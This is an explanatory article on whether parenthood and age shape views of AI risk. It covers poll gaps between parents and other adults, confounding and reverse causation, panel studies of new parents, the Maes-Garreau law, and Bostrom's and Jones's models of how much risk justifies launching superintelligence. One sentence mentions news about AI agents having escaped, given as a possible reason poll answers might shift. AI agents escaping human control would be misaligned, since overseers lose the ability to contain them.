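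Some of these differences could be due to chance, because the surveys did not include many parents. YouGov's article does not give their number, but its percentages allow an estimate. If 44% of parents, 27% of other adults and 31% of everyone surveyed expect AI to improve their lives, then parents make up about 24% of the sample. Other questions imply a figure nearer 20%, so each survey probably included between 200 and 260 parents, about half of them fathers. With groups of that size, chance could fairly easily produce a gap of about 9 points between parents and other adults, or about 15 points between fathers and mothers. The gaps between parents and other adults in hope, excitement and expected effects on their own lives are larger than 9 points. Fathers and mothers differ by 10 to 13 points, which is within the range chance could produce, so those differences are only suggestive.

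### Why hope about AI says little about fear of catastrophe

YouGov did not ask these parents how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe or whether governments should regulate it. A father who likes how AI explains fractions to his daughter can still think there is a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe. He can also expect AI to improve his own life, because he thinks a catastrophe probably won't happen.

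People's attitudes to AI in general are somewhat related to their attitudes to much more powerful AI. In 2018, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, asked 2,000 American adults whether they supported developing AI and, separately, "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The correlation between the two answers was 0.61, according to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*. People who supported one tended to support the other, but there were many exceptions.

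Older and less educated people were more concerned about AI in general. But when GovAI compared people who supported AI to the same degree, those aged 73 or over were more supportive of high-level machine intelligence, and those with a four-year college degree were more opposed to it. Parents could show a similar reversal. They might be more hopeful than other adults about the AI tools they use now but more afraid of future AI, and YouGov's questions would measure only the hope.

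### Polls about extinction, a pause or regulation

A limited search found no poll that compares parents with other adults on extinction risk, regulation or a pause in AI development. One may exist, but pollsters usually divide respondents in other ways. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling organisation, asked 1,007 likely voters how the government should oversee advanced AI. Its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) breaks down their preferences by party, age and gender, and its *AI Crosstabs* (2026) adds race, education and vote in 2024. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults, conducted in June and July, that divided them by party, age and how much they used AI.

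In GovAI's 2018 survey, 12% of respondents expected high-level machine intelligence to be extremely bad for humanity, possibly to the point of extinction. The researchers compared people on 11 characteristics, listed in *Appendix A*, including religion, income and programming experience, but not whether they had children.

Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* surveyed voters under 40 and recorded their relationships and whom they lived with. It may also have recorded whether they had children, which would allow a comparison between parents and other voters. The age limit would make that comparison fairer because it excludes most people whose children have grown up. But someone may oppose giving AI power over government because she thinks it would govern badly, without expecting it to kill anyone.

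Other organisations, including Common Sense Media, Count on Mothers and Capita, have surveyed only parents. Such surveys are a good way to learn what parents want, but they cannot show whether other adults want something different. If such a survey found that 64% of parents thought AI could threaten humanity's survival, a newspaper might report this as parental alarm, even though CNN gave the same figure for Americans in general.

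Comparing a figure from a survey of parents with one from a separate survey of all adults is also unreliable, because the pollsters may have used different wording, recruited respondents differently or asked in different months. A difference between a poll from July 2026 and one from late September could reflect two months of news about escaped AI agents. People may also answer a question about AI regulation differently after ten questions about their children's safety than after questions about the economy.

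### Other differences between parents and non-parents

Even if a pollster asked both groups about extinction and found a gap, parenthood might not be the cause. Parents of young children differ from other adults in many other ways, and any of these could be a confounder, a separate factor that explains the gap. The same problem affects YouGov's results. YouGov weighted its samples by age, gender, education and several other characteristics to make each whole sample resemble the adult population, but this doesn't make the parents resemble the non-parents.

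Age is probably the most important of these differences. Most people with children at home are in the middle of adult life, while the comparison group includes many people in their twenties and many over 60. The table below uses invented numbers to show how this can affect the comparison, assuming that hope about AI depends only on age and not on having children.

| Age | Share who feel hopeful | Of 100 parents of under-18s | Of 100 other adults |
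|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 20% | 10 | 30 |
| 30 to 49 | 35% | 80 | 20 |
| 50 and over | 20% | 10 | 50 |

Of the 100 parents, 32 (2 + 28 + 2) are hopeful, compared with 23 (6 + 7 + 10) of the 100 other adults. Parents seem more hopeful by 9 points, a large part of the 13-point gap that YouGov found, even though a parent and a childless person of the same age are equally likely to be hopeful.

Something like this pattern may exist. GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* reports that in 2018, adults under 38 supported developing AI more than middle-aged and older people did. Those younger adults are now between their mid-twenties and mid-forties, when many people have children at home. The youngest adults today seem to have become gloomier, at least about work. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that seven in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number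 of jobs, and that Generation Z, the youngest group of adults, is the most pessimistic.

Income could matter too. In the 2018 survey, 59% of people with household incomes above $100,000 supported developing AI, compared with 33% of those below $30,000. People with children at home are often at the stage of life when they earn most, while the comparison group includes students and pensioners. GovAI thought people whose jobs were easier to automate might be less enthusiastic about AI, which would be a reaction to what they personally stood to lose.

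Sex probably explains little of the gap between parents and other adults, because each group is about half female. But it seriously confounds comparisons between mothers and fathers. In 2018, women were less supportive than men of both AI and high-level machine intelligence, even after GovAI controlled for education, income and programming experience. Mothers may therefore be warier than fathers only because women are warier than men. A pollster could check by comparing mothers with childless women and fathers with childless men. If both differences were the same size, parenthood would not explain why mothers and fathers disagree.

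AI use is harder to adjust for, because it may partly result from parenthood. In YouGov's surveys, 39% of parents had used AI for advice on a personal matter, compared with 25% of all Americans. This could be a confounder if people who like technology are more likely to have children at home. But 34% of parents had used AI to help with homework, which many of them would not have done without a child at school. If they found it useful and came to like AI as a result, parenthood changed their opinion. In its second survey, YouGov (2026) asked how often people used AI tools, so it could compare parents and non-parents who used them equally often. That comparison would remove the confounder, but it would also remove any real effect of parenthood that works through AI use, so it would be best to publish the results both with and without the adjustment.

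Another problem is that YouGov's "other adults" include parents whose children have grown up. A woman of 60 may care about her 25-year-old son's future as much as she did when he was ten. She may also have grandchildren, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has given grandchildren's future as a reason for his own concern. Suppose that having a child permanently raises the share of people who worry about an AI catastrophe from 40% to 60%. If half of the "other adults" have grown-up children, 50% of that group will worry, and the poll will show a gap of 10 points between parents and others instead of the true 20. A better poll would separate people who never had children, people with children under 18 and people whose children are adults, and compare them at similar ages.

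### When fear of AI affects who has children

Even a poll that accounted for all these differences could be misleading, because fear of AI can affect whether people become parents (reverse causation). David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, has warned about AI for years. He considers human extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course, according to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* He told CNN that he has no children, partly because of what might happen if people lose control of AI. In a poll, Krueger would count as a very worried man without children, and someone might conclude that childlessness had made him worried.

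If enough people decided as he did, they could create a large gap between parents and non-parents. Suppose 1,000 people are worried about AI and 1,000 are not, and all formed their opinions before deciding whether to have children. Suppose 40% of the worried people then have children, compared with 60% of the unworried.

| | Worried | Not worried | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 400 | 600 | 40% |
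| Non-parents | 600 | 400 | 60% |

A pollster who interviewed all 2,000 would find that parents were 20 points less likely to worry. In this example, parenthood changed nobody's mind, and the gap arose because worried people were less likely to become parents. But the pollster might conclude that parenthood makes people complacent, or that parents deny a danger too terrible to think about.

Reverse causation can also hide a real effect. Suppose that 100 of the 600 unworried parents start to worry about AI after their children are born. Now 500 of the 1,000 parents are worried, or 50%, which is still below the 60% of non-parents. The poll would seem to show that parenthood makes people less worried, even though it had the opposite effect. The two groups would look the same only if 200 parents had started to worry.

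Fear of AI has probably kept few Americans from having children, so it is unlikely to explain most of the gap that YouGov found. A parent whose child was ten years old in the spring of 2026 decided to have that child around 2015, when few people outside the field had thought about AI causing extinction. The writer near Philadelphia thought hard about climate change before she had her son, but not about AI. General optimism is a more plausible explanation for the gap. People who expect the future to go well may be more willing both to have children and to welcome a new technology. If so, optimism is a confounder that pollsters rarely measure, and neither parenthood nor fear of AI causes the other.

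Reverse causation could be much stronger among people who work on AI risk or follow the subject closely, because they have had these worries for longer. In an online discussion of whether to have children despite the risk, one participant said they had not had a second child because they had raised their estimate of the chance that advanced AI would arrive by 2040 from 30% to more than 70%. A poll that recorded only whether people had children would not capture this decision, since the participant would count as a parent either way.

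Others decided to have children. An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff are among the most pessimistic forecasters of AI risk, was expecting a child that year and offered this as an example to people who were hesitating. Several participants argued that a happy childhood is worth having even if a catastrophe cuts the life short. Someone who believes this can have children with a p(doom) of 50%, while someone who thinks it wrong to expose a child to such a danger may refuse at 5%. One participant suggested that rapid progress in AI was a reason to have children sooner, because parents might soon need time to cope with other changes and older children need less attention. Fear of AI could therefore bring some births forward and prevent others, so people with high estimates don't necessarily have fewer children.

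Work can also connect parenthood with views of AI risk. Some participants thought the decision to have a child depended on whether it would interfere with their efforts to reduce the risk. *Raising children on the eve of AI*, an essay by a parent, warns in passing that a field would suffer if its members came to see giving up children as a sign of dedication. If that norm took hold in AI safety, the field would contain many worried people who were childless because of long hours and professional expectations.

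A pollster could remove much of the reverse causation by asking parents when their youngest child was born and when they first heard that AI might cause a catastrophe. If the child came first, fear of AI cannot have affected the decision to have that child. The pollster would also have to ask childless people whether AI had influenced their decision about having children, because having many people like Krueger in the comparison group would still distort the result. To account for optimism as well, researchers would have to measure the same people's opinions before and after they had a child.

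## Does having a child change how people judge danger?

A good study of parents and AI would have to question the same people before and after the birth of a child. Several research teams have done this, but they asked about risk-taking, trust and climate change instead of AI. Other researchers have reminded people of parenthood, or shown them a baby, and then measured how they judged danger. These experiments mostly suggest that parenthood makes people more watchful, but the before-and-after studies only partly support this. New parents say they are less willing to take risks, but they don't seem to trust other people less or worry more about the climate.

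### Caution rises before the birth

Görlitz and Tamm (2015), in *Parenthood and Risk Preferences*, used a large German survey that interviews the same households every year. Between 2004 and 2012, interviewers asked people seven times how willing they were to take risks, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (very). About 29,000 people aged 17 to 64 answered at least once, and 1,243 of them had their first child during those years. An earlier study found that answers to this question predicted how people behaved in a lottery experiment with real money.

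Childless people gave an average answer of 5.04 and parents 4.46, but the two groups differ in many other ways, which is also a weakness of the polls on AI. Suppose Eva rates herself 3 every year and has a child, while Finn rates himself 7 every year and does not. Eva is 4 points more cautious than Finn, but having a child did not change her rating.

To avoid this problem, Görlitz and Tamm treated each answer as a sum:

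answer = the person's usual level + effect of the time before or after the birth + effects of age and survey year + chance.

They then compared each person's answers with that person's own average. Each person's usual level is the same every year, so it cancels out. Eva's and Finn's answers all become zero, and the 4-point gap disappears. Anything else that stays constant, such as a person's upbringing, also cancels out, but things that change over time, such as a new relationship, do not.

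The table shows how far people's willingness to take risks fell, compared with their answers more than three years before the birth.

| Time | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Two years before the first birth | −0.25 | −0.32 |
| One year before | −0.35 | −0.24 |
| First year after the birth | −0.60 | −0.36 |
| Child aged one | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| Child aged five | −0.53 | −0.30 |
| Child aged 10 to 12 | −0.38 | −0.29 (not significant) |
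| Child over 18 | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.16 (not significant) |

The largest fall was a little over a quarter of a standard deviation for women and about a fifth for men. Women's answers already averaged 0.87 points below men's, a bigger gap than the effect of a new baby on mothers. The changes in men and women did not differ significantly, and a second child had no significant further effect.

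Parents whose first child was over 18 gave the lowest average answer of any group of parents, 4.33. Estimates that follow the same people over time suggest that having children explains little of the gap between these parents and childless people, although these long-run estimates are imprecise. The gap alone is therefore weak evidence that having children makes people permanently cautious.

More than half of the eventual drop in women's willingness to take risks had already happened by the year before the birth. For men, three quarters of the drop had happened by two years before. A baby cannot affect anyone that early, so something else must explain the early fall. Couples who plan to have a child may start behaving like parents in advance. Görlitz and Tamm suggest that people may settle down first and become more cautious as a result. Marriage alone doesn't explain the fall, because the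 results stayed the same when they controlled for marriage. People may also decide to have a child because they have become more cautious. Comparing the same people over time does not rule this out, because the cause would be a change within the person.

Women's scores fell by about a further 0.25 points between the year before the birth and the year after, a statistically significant drop. This is the best evidence that the birth itself has an effect, though exhaustion or a lower income could partly explain the drop.

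The early fall also makes polls about AI harder to interpret, because a couple trying for a baby count as non-parents even though their attitude to risk may already have changed. It may also have changed back by the time their child is 16, when they still count as parents.

Görlitz and Tamm measured how willing people were to take risks, but not how likely people thought it was that something would go wrong. A woman may give up her motorcycle after her daughter is born because she has more to lose, even if she thinks a crash is exactly as likely as before.

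### Reminding parents that they are parents

Laboratory evidence suggests that parents' estimates of danger can change too. Eibach and Mock (2011), in *The vigilant parent*, reasoned that parents spend so much time protecting children that they come to associate the role with looking out for danger. If so, they should be more vigilant when they are thinking of themselves as parents. In two studies of parents and non-parents, the researchers made the parental role more prominent in some participants' minds. Parents in that group saw greater risks, made more cautious choices and trusted strangers less than the other parents did.

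Eibach and Mock measured perceived risk separately from cautious choices, and both changed when parents thought about parenthood. Because the experiment compares parents with other parents, existing differences between people who have children and people who don't can't explain the result. But it shows the effect of thinking about parenthood, which is not the same as the effect of having a child. A father may spend most of his working day without thinking of himself as a father. The experiment also doesn't show which group was more accurate. The parents with their children in mind may have exaggerated the risks, or the others may have overlooked them.

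Stavrova, Reitz and Evans (2022), in *Temporal dynamics of interpersonal trust during the transition to parenthood*, tested whether parents become less trusting in everyday life. They took 387 people who had their first child during a Dutch survey and compared them with 571 people who stayed childless but resembled them in age, sex, education, income and whether they lived with a partner. Each year, for up to 12 years, participants rated from 0 to 10 whether most people can be trusted.

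After the birth, the parents became more trusting. Their ratings rose by about 0.12 points per year relative to the childless group, which would add up to 1.44 points over 12 years. Trust did not change significantly in anticipation of the birth, and trusting people were no more likely than others to become parents. The model also estimated an immediate drop of 0.21 points after the birth, which narrowly missed statistical significance, so a short period of lower trust is still possible.

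Stavrova and colleagues offer motivated reasoning as one explanation. Parents have to leave their children with babysitters, teachers and bus drivers, which is easier if they believe most people are trustworthy. They did not test this explanation, and they mention others, such as parents coming to know more responsible people. If they are right about motivated reasoning, a parent's wishes can make the world look safer.

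The Dutch findings may be compatible with the experiments. Parents may become wary for a few minutes when something reminds them of their role, but grow more trusting overall through years of mostly good experiences with other adults. The questions also differ, since someone can think "most people" are honest and still distrust a stranger at the playground. Stavrova and colleagues point out that their question does not separate strangers from people the parent knows, and that the Netherlands is an unusually trusting country.

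Reminders of children can also make people more generous. In a field study the researchers cite, shoppers were more likely to give to charities unconnected with children when more children were in the street. The researchers connect this to two motives in parental care. The motive to protect should make parents suspicious, while the motive to nurture should make them kinder and more open to others.

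### When values change the estimate

Kerry and colleagues have also connected the protective motive with politics, arguing that parenthood makes people more socially conservative. In an American study in *Brief Exposure to Infants Activates Social and Intergroup Vigilance* (2020), people who reacted more warmly to pictures of babies were more likely to see the world as dangerous and to hold conservative views. Warmth towards pictures of adults or puppies did not predict this. The result is a correlation, so people who already see the world as dangerous may respond more warmly to babies. Social conservatism also concerns values and policies, so a parent who becomes stricter about drugs has not necessarily raised her estimate of how many people die from them.

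An experiment about children left alone gives clearer evidence that values can affect an estimate of danger. *Confusing Security Risks with Moral Judgments* (Schneier, 2016) describes how participants read about a child left unattended because a car had knocked the mother unconscious, or because she went to work, volunteered, relaxed or met a lover. The other details were the same, so the danger to the child should have been the same too. But participants' ratings of the danger rose with their moral disapproval. On a 10-point scale, their disapproval was just over 3 when the absence was accidental and nearly 8 when the mother met a lover.

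The researchers expected disapproval of the mother to affect estimates of danger less if participants could express it separately. UC Irvine's *Why are we so afraid to leave children alone?* (2016) reports that the effect grew stronger when participants were also asked whether she had done wrong. Even if a mother who leaves her child to meet a lover is probably careless in other ways, that would be a reason to worry about the child in general, not about the particular hour described.

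The same confusion could affect judgements of AI. A parent who thinks it wrong for companies to sell chatbots to children may judge AI more likely to cause a catastrophe, although the two questions have little to do with each other. If the pattern in the UC Irvine study holds, asking parents the two questions separately might not help.

Parents can also mistake a change in themselves for a change in the world, an error that Eibach studied with the psychologists Lisa Libby and Thomas Gilovich. A father who never noticed broken glass in the park until his son began to walk might now see it every week and conclude that the neighbourhood has got worse, when only his attention has changed. A new mother who starts reading about AI could conclude that the danger has grown since her child was born. She might be right, because AI has advanced quickly. To tell how much of the change is in AI and how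 much is in what she reads, she would need evidence from different years, such as results on the same safety test.

### Is vigilance an error?

Researchers have used traffic to study how a baby's presence affects attention, because traffic is dangerous and they can check people's judgments of it. *How We Perceive the World Around Babies* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants watched for oncoming cars in a virtual environment and judged the speed of cars that had passed. They did this near a virtual baby that could crawl, walk or not yet move about. Skin sensors showed that participants' physiological arousal rose near a baby that could crawl or walk, but not near one that couldn't. This arousal was associated with faster reactions to oncoming traffic and with changes in how fast the cars seemed.

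Reacting faster is an improvement if it doesn't come with more false alarms. But judging a car's speed to be 60 kilometres an hour when it is 50 is an error, although it may keep a child safe.

A hypothetical test could distinguish better attention from a greater readiness to see danger. A woman would look at 50 scenes with an approaching car and 50 without one.

| | Cars she notices (of 50) | Cars she reports that aren't there (of 50) | Correct answers (of 100) |
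|---|---|---|---|
| No baby present | 40 | 5 | 85 |
| Baby present, better attention | 46 | 5 | 91 |
| Baby present, readier to see danger | 46 | 20 | 76 |

She misses fewer cars in both cases where she has a baby, so an experimenter who counted only the cars she noticed would think her attention had improved in both. In the last case she is less accurate overall, but she may still be behaving sensibly, because a false alarm delays her a few seconds at the kerb, while a missed car could kill the child.

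*The influence of infantile cues on motivated perception of threats among caregivers* (2025) describes a baby's helplessness as a signal that directs nearby adults' attention towards possible dangers. This response may have protected children throughout human history. But a tendency that helps adults keep a child safe near a road can mislead them when they estimate a probability, because the estimate should be accurate regardless of the consequences of being wrong.

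Having more to lose can also lead people to count their stakes twice. Ben, for example, would lose 300 units in a catastrophe and 2 units under a safety rule that removes 20% of the risk. If he puts the probability of catastrophe at 2%, the rule is worth 0.02 × 0.20 × 300 = 1.2 units to him, and he should oppose it. If having so much to lose makes him vigilant and he doubles his estimate to 4%, the rule seems to be worth 2.4 units, and he supports it. He has then counted his stakes twice, because the 300 units already include everything he fears losing and he raised the probability for the same reason.

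### Do parents worry more about climate change?

Climate change resembles AI risk more closely than traffic does, because it is a collective danger that no parent can prevent alone and much of the harm lies in the future. Many people expect parents to worry about climate change more than non-parents do, because parents want their children to have a secure future. Researchers call this the legacy hypothesis.

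Experiments on environmental concern resemble those on vigilance. *Does having children make us care more about the environment?*, an article in The Conversation, describes a study in which people who took the perspective of a parent became more concerned about climate change and other environmental problems. The article's own research, which followed British households over several years, found little direct evidence that becoming a parent has this effect.

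In *Does having children increase environmental concern?*, Milfont, Poortinga and Sibley (2020) studied 23,027 New Zealanders who answered surveys between 2009 and 2015 and reported 1,522 new children in that time. The researchers registered their main analysis in advance, so they could not pick the one with the most interesting result. They asked participants how far they agreed that climate change is real and that humans cause it, and whether they had made, or would make, sacrifices for the environment.

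None of these answers changed significantly after a birth. For the belief that climate change is real, the estimated change was almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of about 0.06 standard deviations either way. In an unplanned analysis, Milfont and colleagues found that first-time parents became slightly more convinced of this, by 0.09 standard deviations, but the change was no longer statistically significant once they corrected for the number of tests they had run. Only about 400 of the births were first births, so the study could have missed a modest effect on new parents.

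Zoch and Kapelle (2025), in *From parenthood to planet care?*, used the same German survey as Görlitz and Tamm but covered more births and a longer period. They studied 3,746 first or second births between 1984 and 2020 and followed parents until ten years after a birth. They measured the share of people who were "very concerned" about environmental protection and, from 2009, about the impacts of climate change. Around a birth, the changes in these shares ranged from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 1 point. Only the fall in environmental concern in the year before the birth was statistically significant.

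Mothers and fathers differed in some ways that the averages do not show. After a first birth, women became less concerned about climate change, and the fall was significant in every later year. Men became more concerned, but the rise was significant only as the child grew older. Concern for environmental protection moved the opposite way, falling among fathers and rising among mothers. It is hard to see why parenthood would make mothers worry more about the environment but less about the climate. With so many comparisons between sexes, topics and years, some of these differences may be due to chance.

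If some parents do become less concerned, it could be because they have less time to think about distant problems. Zoch and Kapelle think parents may also be in denial during a stressful period. Or parents may be justifying their own behaviour, since a baby brings more washing, heating and car journeys, and it is uncomfortable to do these things while believing that they harm the planet. Denial and self-justification would be motivated reasoning, but a lack of time would not, and we can't tell from the survey which explanation is right.

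### What this implies for AI

The studies measured several different things, and a change in one of them need not affect p(doom).

| Measure | Source | Relation to p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take risks | Görlitz and Tamm | None directly, because people can avoid a risk without thinking it more likely |
| Perceived risk | Eibach and Mock | Close, but "risk" may also include how bad the harm would be |
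| Trust in most people | Stavrova and colleagues | Indirect, for example through trust in the people who develop AI |
| Concern | Zoch and Kapelle | Mixes probability, stakes and how often someone thinks about the danger |
| Belief that a danger is real | Milfont and colleagues | Related, but gives no probability for the worst outcomes |

The climate studies are the best guide to how parenthood affects beliefs about a distant danger, and they suggest that its average effect is small. The traffic experiment is a poor guide to beliefs about AI because a parent at the roadside can see the child and the car together, pull the child back, and soon find out whether the car was close. A parent reading about AI can do none of these things, and may never learn whether her fear was justified.

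Parenthood could still affect beliefs about AI more than beliefs about climate change. People can draw on a great deal of evidence when judging whether climate change is real, but they have little to go on when estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe. Some forecasters also expect the danger within ten years, so the parent of a toddler may picture it happening to a young child rather than to a grown one or a grandchild.

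Being reminded of their children may affect parents' estimates of AI risk more than parenthood itself does. News about AI often concerns children, as in stories about homework or chatbots, and may remind people that they are parents just before they think about the risks. A pollster could test this by asking a random half of parents about their children before asking for their p(doom), and the other half afterwards. If the first group gave higher estimates, the difference could not be due to age, income or any effect that fear of AI has on who becomes a parent. The pollster should also ask parents how much they would lose in a catastrophe and which policies they support, because the reminder might change those answers without changing their p(doom).

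## Do people predict that AI will arrive within their own lifetimes?

The Maes-Garreau law is the claim that people predict a life-saving technology will arrive just before they expect to die. For example, an older person who hopes AI will cure ageing may fear that it will come too late for him. If he wants the cure badly enough, he might persuade himself that AI will arrive in time.

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed the pattern among colleagues who hoped to become immortal by "uploading", or copying their minds into computers. For a talk in 1993, she gathered every public prediction of uploading she could find and compared the predicted dates with the years the predictors would turn 70. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched in every case. But Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data, so nobody can check how many people she counted or how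 close the matches were.

Kevin Kelly, an editor at Wired magazine, told this story in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007) and named the law after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. He also collected predicted dates for the singularity, the moment when AI overtakes humans and the future becomes impossible to imagine. About half of the dates fell within the predictor's lifetime, assuming that everyone lives to 100. This is weak support for the law, because with that assumption any date in the next 60 years would fall within a 40-year-old's lifetime.

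Kelly's wording of the law is also looser than Maes's observation, because it covers favourable predictions that fall at any time before the predictor's death, not just those that fall shortly before it. Kelly suggests that such predictions could arise without wishful thinking, because people find it hard to imagine the world after they are gone and so tend to picture a future they could live to see.

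### Testing the law

If the law were exactly true, age would determine a person's prediction. Suppose everyone expects to die at 80 and predicts that AI will arrive that year. A 30-year-old would say AI is 50 years away, a 50-year-old would say 30 years, and a 70-year-old would say 10. The correlation between age and predicted time to AI would be −1. Real predictions vary for many other reasons, so the correlation would be weaker, but it should still be clearly negative.

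AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between people's age and how far off they expected AI to be. Older people expected it very slightly sooner, but age accounted for only about 0.03% of the variation in answers. The collection has fewer than 100 dated predictions, so chance could have moved the correlation by about 0.2 in either direction. The result rules out a strong effect but not a weak one. AI Impacts notes that another influence could also hide the effect. For example, older researchers may have watched earlier forecasts fail and learned to give later dates.

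The organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used the 95 that gave some idea of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor had given a range. For 55 predictions, the researchers could also estimate when the predictor would die. Only 12 of these (22%) put the arrival of AI within five years of the predictor's estimated death.

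Sotala had earlier reported a simpler test in the discussion of Armstrong's 2012 blog post *AI timeline predictions*. He assumed that all the predictors would live to 80 and checked whether they had predicted AI before that age. Of 65 predictions, 31 fell within the predictor's lifetime. Some people had made several predictions, so he also counted only each person's earliest, and 19 of those 46 fell within the predictor's lifetime.

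These counts are slightly biased against the law, because Sotala included people of unknown age if they would obviously be dead by the date they predicted. He could calculate the exact gap between the predicted arrival of AI and the predictor's expected death for 37 people, of whom 18 predicted AI by the year of their expected death and 19 predicted it later. Nine of the 37 dates fell in the last ten years of the predictor's expected life and five in the ten years after it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

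Some predictions will fall close to the predictor's death even if nobody is thinking about death. More than a third of the 95 predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. A 60-year-old might say "20 years" only because everyone else does, and the predicted date would still fall when they are 80. A fair test would randomly pair the ages and predictions many times and count how often a date fell within five years of death. The results would support the law only if the real pairs met that criterion more often than the random ones.

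A different motive may explain why so many people predict AI in about 20 years. Armstrong and Sotala mention the theory that such a date lets a researcher claim to be working on something important, while ensuring that nobody can prove him wrong during his career. If people of all ages choose dates for that reason, their age will be almost uncorrelated with the number of years they predict until AI, as AI Impacts found. But people could also choose 20 years because they expect AI to require several more breakthroughs and have no better way to guess how long those will take.

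One well-known finding from the same paper, that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, is wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that Armstrong and Sotala misread a spreadsheet column. The label "expert authority" described how someone had reached a prediction, such as by intuition, not whether that person was an expert. Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups.

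Armstrong sorted the predictors by occupation instead. Among people working on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match humans at most mental tasks, 54% of predictions were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. The mistake does not affect the tests of the Maes-Garreau law, which used predictors' ages and not their expertise.

### Would human-level AI save anyone's life?

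AI Impacts suggests why the law could fail for human-level AI but hold for other technologies. If the law arises from a wish to escape death, it should apply most strongly to technologies that might prevent death, such as uploading and the singularity, rather than to a machine that can merely do a person's job. The later tests do not contradict Maes's count, because her count concerned uploading.

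How much this reply helps depends on what each predictor believed. Maes's colleagues thought that the first superhuman AI would quickly work out how to upload them, so they expected it to save them from death almost as soon as it arrived. Someone who thought of AI as a better chess player had no such reason to want it soon. A good test would be to ask people whether they expect AI to prolong their own lives, and then look for the pattern only among those who say yes.

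The test would also have to separate people who hope for AI from people who fear it. A 60-year-old who wants AI might wishfully predict that it will arrive before he dies, while one who fears it might wishfully predict that it will arrive after. In a sample with both kinds of people, these errors could cancel out and leave a correlation near zero. AI Impacts suggests checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. That link would be consistent with wishful thinking, although general optimism could also explain it.

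All these predictions date from 2012 or earlier, when few people expected human-level AI within ten years. The law is hard to test on people who now expect it that soon. If a 35-year-old and a 65-year-old both predict 2035, each is predicting AI within their lifetime, but not close to their expected death. People in their late seventies and eighties would be more informative, because for them ten years could determine whether they live to see AI.

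### How age changes the stakes

Age can affect how soon people want AI even if it doesn't affect when they expect it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom analyses this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. Everyone alive today will die without some medical breakthrough, and superintelligence might provide one. He considers only people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work.

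In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left. Superintelligence would either kill everyone at once, with probability x, or keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to the average person's 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

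A patient can also postpone surgery in the hope of a safer operation. Bostrom therefore supposes that safety research gradually reduces the risk, while people continue to die of ordinary causes. Rearranging his formula shows that a person's life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place once the risk has fallen to

P = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r).

Here m₀ is the person's annual death rate now, m₁ is the much lower rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which the risk falls. Someone with a high death rate has less time to wait for safer AI, so P is higher.

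Suppose Greta is 30 and has about 50 years left, so her m₀ is 1/50, and Hugo is 78 and has about 10 years left, so his is 1/10. Both think a launch today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and both expect that risk to fall by a tenth each year. P is about 15% for Greta, so she should want to wait 11 years, and about 48% for Hugo, so he should want to wait only four months. Like Ana and Ben, who disagreed about a safety rule, they want different policies because their stakes differ. If both put today's risk at 10%, however, both would favour an immediate launch.

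The economist Charles Jones also found that longer life can justify a lot of risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he calculates how large a one-off risk of extinction society should accept if AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. Under a common assumption about how quickly extra income loses its value, the acceptable risk is 4.9%. Even infinite income would raise it only to 7.1%, because people who are already rich gain little from more money. But if AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived to 200 on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk would rise to 29%.

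Jones's model has no age groups, but one can apply his formula to Greta and Hugo separately, keeping his assumption that people value each year slightly less than the one before. The table compares the results with those from Bostrom's models.

| | Greta, 50 years left | Hugo, 10 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: highest acceptable risk if AI adds 20 years of life and waiting is impossible | 29% | 67% |
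| Bostrom: risk at which to launch if safety research continues | 15% | 48% |
| Jones: highest acceptable risk if AI only speeds up growth | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| Jones: highest acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate | 38% | 49% |

Age makes almost no difference if AI only makes people richer, but it matters if AI also prolongs life. In Jones's formula, both of them would double their remaining years, but Hugo's extra years would begin sooner, so they count for more.

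These percentages illustrate the reasoning and are not recommendations. Jones's model leaves out the option of waiting for safer AI. It also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though he acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse. Bostrom stresses that his models do not justify any particular policy on their own, partly because a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. Some of his refinements favour longer waits, such as allowing for people's dislike of gambling with their own lives.

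Still, the models show that an older person can want faster progress without underestimating the danger. Suppose Hugo says that the risk is 10% and that AI companies should hurry. He would still want to hurry if he thought the risk was 30%, whereas Greta would then prefer to wait about six years. So his support for speed is not evidence that he chose a low number to justify what he wants. To show that his estimate is biased, a critic would have to show that he weighed the evidence unevenly.

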